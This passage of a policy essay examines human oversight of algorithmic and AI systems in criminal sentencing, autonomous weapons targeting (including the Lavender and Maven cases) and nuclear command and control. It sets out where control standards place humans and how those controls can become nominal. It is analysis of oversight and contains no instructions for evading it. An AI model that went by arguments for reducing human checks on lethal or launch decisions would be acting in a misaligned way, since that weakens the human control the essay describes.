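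Some courts in Asia use tools that suggest a sentence rather than a risk score. In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using software that recommends sentences based on past cases, initially for drug possession and rape. The judge may depart from the recommendation. Some Chinese courts have software that finds similar cases, suggests a sentence, and flags a draft judgment that differs too much from those in similar cases. Chinese sentencing guidelines suit such software because judges start from a baseline and adjust it by percentages for factors such as surrendering to the police.

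Judges in Malaysia and China formally keep the decision, as judges in Virginia do, but their software proposes a sentence rather than only a risk score. A judge can simply adopt a recommendation of "ten months" but must still decide what a risk score of 5 means for the sentence. In China, the flags and possible scrutiny from supervisors add pressure to adopt the recommendation.

### What judges do with the scores

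Virginia's courts had used risk scores for about two decades before the new statute. From the early 2000s, sentencing guidelines recommended alternatives to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders with low scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff, who were otherwise similar. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the scores influenced judges, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative and seemed to use the scores less over time.

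Stevenson and Doleac also compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. They found no overall fall in the incarceration of nonviolent offenders and no robust evidence of less reoffending. This is partly because young people get high scores, since youth predicts crime, but judges treat youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but if judges had complied fully, it would have risen by 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

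The judges may have been right about young defendants, since a teenager can be both more likely to reoffend and less to blame. Other uses of their discretion are harder to defend. Racial disparities grew in the courts where scores had the most influence, partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores.

A recommendation can sway a judge even if it contains no new information. In June 2011, Kentucky began explicitly recommending leniency to bail judges in cases below a certain risk score, which the judges could already see. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that they made mistakes less damaging to judges, who could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed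 a crime.

Something similar may have happened with sex offenders in Virginia, where incarceration fell even though high scores authorised longer sentences and low scores did not authorise shorter ones. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may therefore give a judge the political cover to be lenient. That can help defendants, but it also makes the judge feel less answerable for the decision.

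Some judges improve on the algorithm when they override it, but others do worse. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of 62 bail judges, some did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, while the weaker judges often jailed people for living in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Giving every judge the same power to override therefore improves decisions for some defendants and worsens them for others.

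Researchers can't observe how a jailed person would have behaved if released, so it is hard to measure how good judges' decisions are. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reduced this problem by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge did not see it and 75.5% when the judge did. Seeing the PSA did not make the judge better at demanding cash bail only from people who would otherwise miss court or offend again. Following the PSA automatically would generally have been worse, because it too often recommended cash bail for people who would have attended court and not reoffended without it.

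A newer trial in Utah found the opposite pattern, with judges much harsher than the PSA. Judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. In the 9,855 cases that Imai and colleagues analysed, judges who did not see the PSA demanded cash bail from about 80% of the people it would have released, compared with about 72% for judges who saw it. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm one thinks needless bail does compared with the crimes that bail might have prevented.

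Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges, and find no evidence of over-reliance. This is reassuring about points systems, but it may not apply to language models, which can give a judge several persuasive paragraphs in favour of a particular sentence rather than just a score such as 5 out of 6.

### Language models as sentencers

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argue that models whose sentences are closer to the judges' average are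 also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

A model can be closer than individual judges to their average sentence and still be further from the just one. Suppose five judges impose 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 years for the same crime, for an average of 5, and a model always proposes 6. The judges' sentences differ from that average by a mean of 2.4 years, and the model's by only 1 year. But if the just sentence is 3 years, the model is wrong by 3 years, while the judges are wrong by an average of 2.4.

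Averaging can still reduce error. In this example, the average of 5 years is wrong by only 2 years, less than the typical judge's error, because some of the judges' individual errors cancel out. But averaging does not remove errors that judges share. If most of them punish one group too severely, the average will also be too severe, and a model that matches it will repeat the mistake in every case.

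Later events provide a partial check on bail decisions, because they show whether a released defendant comes to court, but they cannot show whether six years was the right sentence for a rape. That depends partly on how much weight a court should give to retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation and public safety, and judges who disagree about the weighting may not be making errors.

*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study also from Haifa, used real cases and found that models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' sentences and were similarly severe. This suggests that models can distinguish what courts regard as serious crimes from lesser ones. It also means that they have learned existing practice, including any injustice in it.

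Consistent answers are a weak sign of good judgment, because models tend to give similar answers in general. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable and found that the models' answers varied much less. Consistency also depends on the task. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) reports a small experiment with older models in which Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in an invented discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

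### Whether the reservation protects the defendant

The best argument for giving judges structured advice is that they are often inconsistent without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released people with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. In simulations, following an algorithm could have cut misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Defendants can also challenge a wrong entry in printed advice, which they can't do with a judge's unspoken hunch. In Kentucky, recommendations helped some defendants get lenient bail terms they would not otherwise have received.

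Risk scores address only part of a sentence's purpose, because they predict behaviour but do not measure blame. A judge who gives them too much weight may punish people for belonging to a group that often reoffends. Evidence from Virginia and Kentucky shows that scores and recommendations change some outcomes, but a defendant can seldom prove that their own case was affected. After *Loomis*, a judge can answer such a complaint by saying that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

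On balance, letting judges use scores but leaving the decision to them protects defendants, though unevenly. It spared many young Virginians the longer sentences their scores implied, but how much it helps depends on the judge. Banning scores would not solve that problem, and it would leave defendants with the inconsistency that the scores were meant to reduce.

Three additions would strengthen the protection. Courts could refuse to use tools with secret weights, so that defendants can dispute how a score was calculated as well as the facts behind it. Judges could record a provisional decision before they see the score, as Dominguez Braswell suggests for other AI tools. Judges could also be required to explain why they followed a recommendation, as well as why they departed from one. If only the judges who depart have to explain themselves, following the recommendation is safer for them,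 even when it is worse for the defendant.

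## Human judgment over lethal force

A defendant can appeal a harsh sentence, but a person whom an army has decided to kill usually doesn't know about the decision and can't contest it. Human judgment therefore has to come before the weapon strikes. Most governments accept that people should exercise such judgment, but they disagree about when in an attack it has to happen and whether one decision can cover many deaths.

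### An attack in six steps

Suppose an army wants to destroy enemy rocket launchers hidden in a valley. It has armed drones that can circle for hours and recognise a launcher by its shape. The attack has six steps:

1. Design: engineers train the software and set how confident it must be before it treats a vehicle as a launcher.
2. Setting parameters: a commander chooses the type of target, the area, the hours and the maximum number of strikes.
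3. Target nomination: the software picks out a vehicle and labels it a launcher.
4. Approval: an operator looks at the image and confirms or rejects the target. With some weapons, nobody does this.
5. Final guidance: the drone steers itself into the vehicle.
6. Abort: until the last seconds, someone may be able to call off the strike.

Step 2 can matter as much as step 4, which gets most of the public debate. Suppose the valley contains 10 launchers and 200 civilian trucks, and the software recognises 90% of launchers but mistakes 1% of trucks for launchers. It will nominate about 9 launchers and 2 trucks, so nearly one nomination in five is wrong. If the commander limits the attack to the hours of a curfew, when only 20 trucks are on the road, the expected number of trucks nominated falls to 0.2, and only about one nomination in 46 is wrong. An operator at step 4 might also catch the two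 trucks, but only with a clear image and enough time to study it.

### Where each standard places the human

Campaigners prefer the standard of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. It means that people must understand and be able to direct each use of force. Some supporters take this to mean that a person must approve every target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, also uses the phrase but asks for less. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in September 2026, records the ICRC's position that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require humans to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. In the valley, a commander could do much of this at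 step 2 by setting tight limits. The ICRC also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as a launcher. A house that is a target only because officers are meeting inside may no longer be one by the time the weapon arrives.

The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a UN expert group's draft, uses the standard of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this standard, the amount of human involvement depends on the situation, so a weapon used over open sea might need less than one used over a town. Canada's delegate said that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack.

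Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets the American standard. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but nobody has to approve each target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it permits such weapons if they pass the required reviews. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. In the valley, American officials could satisfy the directive by testing and reviewing the drone and letting a commander decide where and when to send it.

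The directive was apparently still in force in mid-2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treats it as the existing rule and notes that "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition.

The table shows where each standard would place a person in the attack on the valley.

| Step | Meaningful human control | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
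|---|---|---|---|
| Design | People must be able to understand and predict the weapon | Much the same | Testing, and senior review for most autonomous weapons |
| Setting parameters | A person sets strict limits | A person sets limits that suit the situation | A commander decides how to use the weapon |
| Target nomination | Software may do it | Software may do it | Software may do it |
| Approval | Required on the strictest reading | Depends on the situation | Not required |
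| Final guidance | Software may do it | Software may do it | Software may do it |
| Abort | A person must be able to step in | A person must be able to deactivate the weapon | The weapon must stop or ask an operator if it can't stay within the commander's limits |

### The UN text of September 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

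By September the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, was proposing "control and human judgment", a new word order in which "human" described only the judgment. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that someone had to control the weapon continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms were only one part of the control an armed force needs. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. In its statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked states to keep "human" modifying both words.

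Another proposed edit would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this contradicted the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds. Bangladesh, by contrast, feared that "indirect" control could become merely procedural, and that saying commanders "can limit" an attack would make safeguards optional.

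The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report affirms that compliance with the law requires control and human judgment. But Türkiye said on the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, that it did not understand this to create a new legal standard or to require constant direct control.

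The chair also dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters from the text because some states thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others had further provisions weakened. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or whether weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It therefore covers less of step 1 in the valley example, where engineers determine how often the software will mistake a truck for a launcher.

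The group made progress on which weapons count as autonomous. The chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It also matters who picks the targets. If personnel identify a particular formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen the targets. But a weapon can still count as autonomous if they name only a category, such as any launcher in the valley, and the weapon decides which vehicles qualify.

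The treaty's review conference met in November to decide what to do with the text. According to the legal news service Jurist, opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia prevented the 128 member states from starting treaty negotiations. The conference instead told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

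There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, and the ordinary law of war applies to them. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. The main text on precautions, Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Anna Greipl writes in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) that experts widely assume these are human beings, but that the law rarely makes this explicit. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol.

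### A bill that would write the American standard into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would write the department's policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would urge the military to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

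The directive does not define appropriate human judgment. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, divides such judgment for autonomous weapons into two levels, based on the risk to human life if the weapon fails. Level 1 covers little or no risk, and Level 2 covers moderate to high risk. The levels do not specify what a person has to consider, or for how long, before the weapon kills someone.

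The bill's more concrete provisions would require operators to monitor deployed weapons consistently and be able to shut down one that behaves in unintended ways. A weapon would have to finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get an operator's input before continuing. The bill does not require human approval of each target. The committee's version would also require the department to keep records of how weapons selected their targets and a register of failures and near misses. Testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

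The Coons–Reed bill includes an exception for weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The defence secretary could exempt such a weapon from the bill's main requirements after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. This is close to Moor's argument about cars that are safest when nobody can override them. A separate ban on using lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment would still apply, but the bill's definition of those levels makes it hard to tell what the ban would add.

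The provisions do not appear to be law yet. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defence bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Both chambers have to pass the same text. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number.

### Dignity, and Heller's reply

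Many opponents of autonomous weapons think that better accuracy would not make them acceptable. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made this argument in a 2013 report and in later work. Its main steps are these:

1. Killing a person with due respect for their dignity requires someone to recognise that a human life is at stake and to decide that it must end.
2. Only a being that understands what death means can do this.
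3. A machine has no such understanding, so it handles the target as a set of data points.
4. Being killed by a machine therefore violates a person's dignity, even if the person is a lawful target and no one else is hurt.

In *The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), international law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and feels compassion. Psychological research suggests that fear, anger, exhaustion and prejudice distort what people perceive and decide, especially in combat. Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law of war better than human soldiers ever have.

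The argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity also applies to much ordinary warfare. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates and may never learn who was there. If dignity requires somebody to consider each victim, most artillery and bombing violates it. If it only requires an officer to decide that the people in a certain place may be killed, a commander who sends autonomous drones to that place has met the requirement. The argument therefore gives little reason to single out autonomous weapons.

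A narrower version of the argument still holds. A soldier with a lawful target in view may decide not to shoot, perhaps because the enemy is wounded or plainly terrified, while a weapon that follows the law exactly would still fire. Heller can answer that anger leads soldiers to break the law more often than pity leads them to show more restraint than it requires. That may well be true, but nobody has reliable figures on how often either happens.

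Heller's own comparison also has a weakness. It sets real soldiers against future machines, but the same fallible people will build those machines and choose their parameters. Greipl gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data, and an officer who also finds the movement suspicious is unlikely to notice the mistake.

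### Gaps in responsibility

Suppose one of the drones hits a truck carrying a family. The engineers had disclosed the 1% error rate, the commander stayed within the approved limits, and no operator saw the image. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that in such a case we could not fairly blame the programmers, the commander or the machine. He thought a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

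This argument also depends on the assumption that people answer for deaths in war much more often than they do, so the reply to it resembles Heller's. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, so an honest mistake is not a crime. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. Humans made the decisions throughout, and the US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody.

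Legislators could also close much of the accountability gap without requiring a person to approve every target, by making commanders answerable for the limits they set and requiring the records of target selection that the Senate committee wants. A state is in any case responsible under international law for what its armed forces do with their weapons. The accountability argument is stronger against weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, since it would be unfair to blame a commander for an attack that no test had suggested was possible. The UN group's decision to cut its references to predictability and traceability is therefore more damaging than it looks.

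### Lavender

The best-known dispute about AI in targeting concerns Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad but did not fire weapons itself. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. His article, *'Lavender'*, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously. They said that in the early weeks of the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

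According to these officers, the army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample and finding the system right in about 90% of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers also said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

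The Israeli army denied most of this. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. It also rejected the claim about permitted civilian deaths.

Both sides thus accept that Lavender existed and that people were involved before each strike. They disagree about what those people did, and outsiders can't settle this without the army's records. If the officers are right, the formal approval at step 4 added little beyond a check of the target's sex. If the army is right, Lavender was ordinary decision support. Either way, the rules on autonomous weapons would not cover it, because a person approved each target before a pilot dropped the bomb.

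### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven, a US military system that runs on software from Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find and choose targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but the figure does not measure how much time anyone spent on a given strike, because many officers work at once and planners prepare some targets long before a war.

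One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to *Newsweek*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Those explanations place the failure at different steps in the attack. If a database still listed the school as a military site, the error occurred before nomination, and an officer who conscientiously approved the target from the same file might have missed it. A rule requiring human approval would then have made no difference, while a duty to check for recent images might have. If officers ignored warnings because they trusted the system, the failure was at the approval itself. Investigators who establish only whether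 a human approved the strike would not distinguish between these two failures.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time of the Minab strike, just after the company's dispute with the Defense Department over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to agree.

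Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons was based on the limits of current AI. In a statement on February 26, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was not yet reliable enough to power such weapons, but accepted that they might one day prove critical for national defence. His objection loses its justification as the models improve, whereas Heyns's would remain.

When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The department labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", a term normally meant for suppliers that might be under a foreign adversary's influence, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

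OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. The company said the terms bar the military from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The protection therefore depends on Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each target and which the department can rewrite.

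Even Anthropic's stricter terms would probably not have covered the strike on Minab. *The Next Web* reported in June that Amodei did not know whether or how Claude was used in it, and that he said a human makes the final decision. A system that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon, so a supplier's ban on such weapons would still allow its model to be used to help choose whom to kill.

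## Nuclear launch and the decision to go to war

Governments that resist limits on autonomous weapons often accept a stricter rule for nuclear ones. The US military, for example, has promised for years to keep a human in the loop for nuclear launch. Hardly anyone wants software to give the order, but people disagree about how much it may do to prepare the decision, because a president who is told that missiles are coming has only minutes to check the warning.

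### From warning to launch

Only the president can order American nuclear forces to fire. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows an imagined Russian attack through the US command system. Warning time would be 15 to 30 minutes for missiles from another continent, but might be only a few minutes for missiles from a submarine or a nearby country. The table shows the main steps.

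| Step | What people do | Where AI is used or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Officers judge whether infrared satellites have seen a launch, and look for confirmation from radar | Combining sensor data and filtering out false alarms |
| Conferences | Commanders assess the threat and then brief the president | Decision aids that interpret the attack |
| Order | The president picks an option and proves their identity with codes from a card | Drawing up and comparing options |
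| Transmission | A command centre sends the crews a short encrypted message | Managing communications and spotting tampering |
| Launch | At least two people verify the message and act on it | Checking codes and monitoring the weapons |

Most of these uses are still proposals, and the military discloses little about what it already has in place.

The president gets only part of the warning time, since officers need some of it to confirm the attack and some to send the order. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he might have six minutes to decide. But the deadline applies only if the president wants to fire before the enemy's missiles land. American submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate later. Hays notes that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions or after the whole attack.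 The time pressure that makes AI attractive therefore results partly from policy.

### Positive human action

A positive human action is a deliberate act that a person must perform before a nuclear weapon can be used, such as two officers each turning a key. A system that fired unless somebody stopped it would not require such an act, even if a person were watching it.

The U.S. Congress used the phrase in Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025. Congress declared there that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and listed among those safeguards the "principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

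"Execution" covers what happens after the president decides, but not the warning and advice that come before, which the 2024 White House framework covered. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, repeated the framework's promise before the Senate, but also said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

Section 1638 is also only a statement of policy. It does not forbid any particular act, make an official responsible for compliance or cut off funding. If the Defense Department bought software that automated a step in the launch process, it could argue that the safeguards were still intact, and the section gives nobody the job of ruling on that argument. Under a prohibition, the department's lawyers could block the purchase, and an officer could refuse to use the software on the ground that using it was illegal. A court might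 still never hear a case, since secrecy would hide most breaches and few people could show that one had harmed them.

### A ban that is not yet law

The Senate committee bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law would also bar the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

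The committee left out a wider proposal, a bill introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand on June 2, 2026, that would also ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. The president chooses from a menu of options, so if software has decided which cities and bases each option would destroy, it has made much of the decision before the president sees it. The case against the ban is that better planning tools might find options that kill fewer civilians, a benefit that Congress mentioned in Section 1638.

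The committee's wording is ambiguous, because a president who orders a launch after reading an AI assessment has arguably used AI "for" the decision. But the committee endorsed AI in general and omitted the targeting ban, so it probably meant only that AI may not give the order. On that reading, AI could still provide the warning and the options.

The ban has not become law. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The full Senate had still not passed a version by mid-October, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's text with the committee's. In mid-November, Democrats were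 trying to remove an unrelated measure on Israel from the bill (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026).

### Promises between governments

In 2022 Britain, France and the United States told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the broadest international promise because it covers the warning as well as the launch. China joined a narrower one in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia has joined neither promise.

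In late 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia were among those that voted against. The United States already had its own policy of keeping a human in the loop, so opposing the resolution did not mean supporting launch by machine. The votes suggest that the two states with the largest arsenals did not want others to define what keeping a human in the loop requires.

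The most recent promise is also the vaguest. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, also quotes him as saying that no "major military operation" should start unless a human is involved.

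Bessent's wording implies that the machine makes the decision and a human is only "involved", a requirement an officer could meet by watching a screen. He did not explain what makes an operation "major", and the story does not record him mentioning nuclear weapons. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China's account said only that AI should stay "always under human control", a phrase China had already used after the leaders' September summit, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

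At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to open a line of communication about AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If the line works, a government could use it to ask whether an alarming signal was a malfunction, which may prevent more harm than another general promise. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

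### Petrov and Perimeter

*The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman's history of the end of the Cold War arms race, describes two Soviet cases that show how much a rule about the launch decision can fail to cover.

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

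Petrov had no power to launch nuclear weapons. His job was to report what the satellites had detected, so a law that reserved only the launch decision for humans would have let the Soviet Union replace him with software. Section 1638 would probably allow such a replacement too, as long as people still carried out the president's order. The promise that Britain, France and the United States made in 2022 would make replacing someone in his role much harder.

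Petrov used knowledge about how a war would probably start, which the satellite system lacked. He later said that he had been far from certain, and another officer might have passed the warning on, so his decision does not prove that people judge alarms better than machines. In November 1979, when a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real Soviet attack, officers checked the sensors directly and found no sign of an attack. In both cases, people could compare the computer's warning with an independent source.

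The Soviet Union put its Perimeter system into service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Once the leaders switched it on in a crisis, it monitored sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether the high command was still communicating. If it detected explosions and the command had gone silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but the country did not build it.

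The officers' act would count as a positive human action. But they would sit underground with no political authority, and know little about the attack beyond the machine's output. They seem to have nothing to decide except whether to disobey. British submarine captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed. The letter at least records an elected leader's choice, though the leader made it without knowing anything about the war.

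Perimeter also gave leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, a benefit that its Western name, "Dead Hand", obscures. Leaders who trusted that their country would retaliate even if they died could wait longer before deciding. Automating one part of the launch process can therefore give humans more time to decide in another part.

### A president with six minutes

Suppose that during a crisis in Europe, satellites detect faint heat signatures over Russia. An AI system combines them with radar data and intercepted messages, and reports a 97% chance that missiles will hit American silos in 14 minutes. Planning software recommends one of three responses. The president asks how the system reached that figure, and nobody in the conference can explain in the time left. The president chooses the recommended response and reads out the codes, and two officers in each launch centre turn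 their keys.

People performed every act that Section 1638 protects. But software had determined that an attack was under way and selected which responses to offer, and the president could only accept its assessment or reject it and risk the country if it was right. Hays also warns that newer networks, some of them commercial, may feed data into the same assessment without the rigorous certification for nuclear use that the military gives its dedicated warning satellites.

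Even with a highly accurate warning system, a president could not be sure an alarm was real, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm only once in 20 years, while a real attack happens once in 500 years. Over 500 years, it would raise 25 false alarms and one true one. An attack is more likely in a crisis, which makes an alarm more credible, but nobody knows by how much.

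### Whether better warning buys time

The same figures can be used to argue for AI in early warning. If the system cut false alarms to one every 100 years, there would be five instead of 25 over the same period, meaning 20 fewer chances to start a war by mistake. Hays argues that well-designed AI could also clarify warning data sooner, leaving time for longer discussions among more people. A ban on AI in warning systems might therefore leave the decision to humans but give them worse information.

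Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call this gain in time an illusion. Their argument is that:

1. Tests can show how often a system is right on average, but not whether it is right about the alarm on the screen.
2. AI can make mistakes that no person would, and an enemy may be able to provoke them.
3. A false alarm could be catastrophic, so people have to check every warning.
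4. Checking takes longer when nobody can see how the system reached its conclusion, and may use up the minutes that it saved.

The fourth step is less certain than the others. If the system saves three minutes and officers need four to check its answer, the president loses a minute. But officers already have to check warnings from older systems, so AI causes a delay only if its answers take longer to verify. The best check is an independent sensor such as radar, which cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, and software cannot shorten that wait. AI is more likely to save time by finding an innocent explanation, such as sunlight on clouds, that officers can quickly confirm.

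This suggests a limit that none of the bills contains. Governments could treat an AI's assessment as a reason to doubt an alarm, but never as one of the independent confirmations of an attack. Mistakenly doubting a real alarm might delay retaliation, but surviving submarines could still carry it out, and nobody could undo a launch made in response to a false alarm.

### Deciding to start a war

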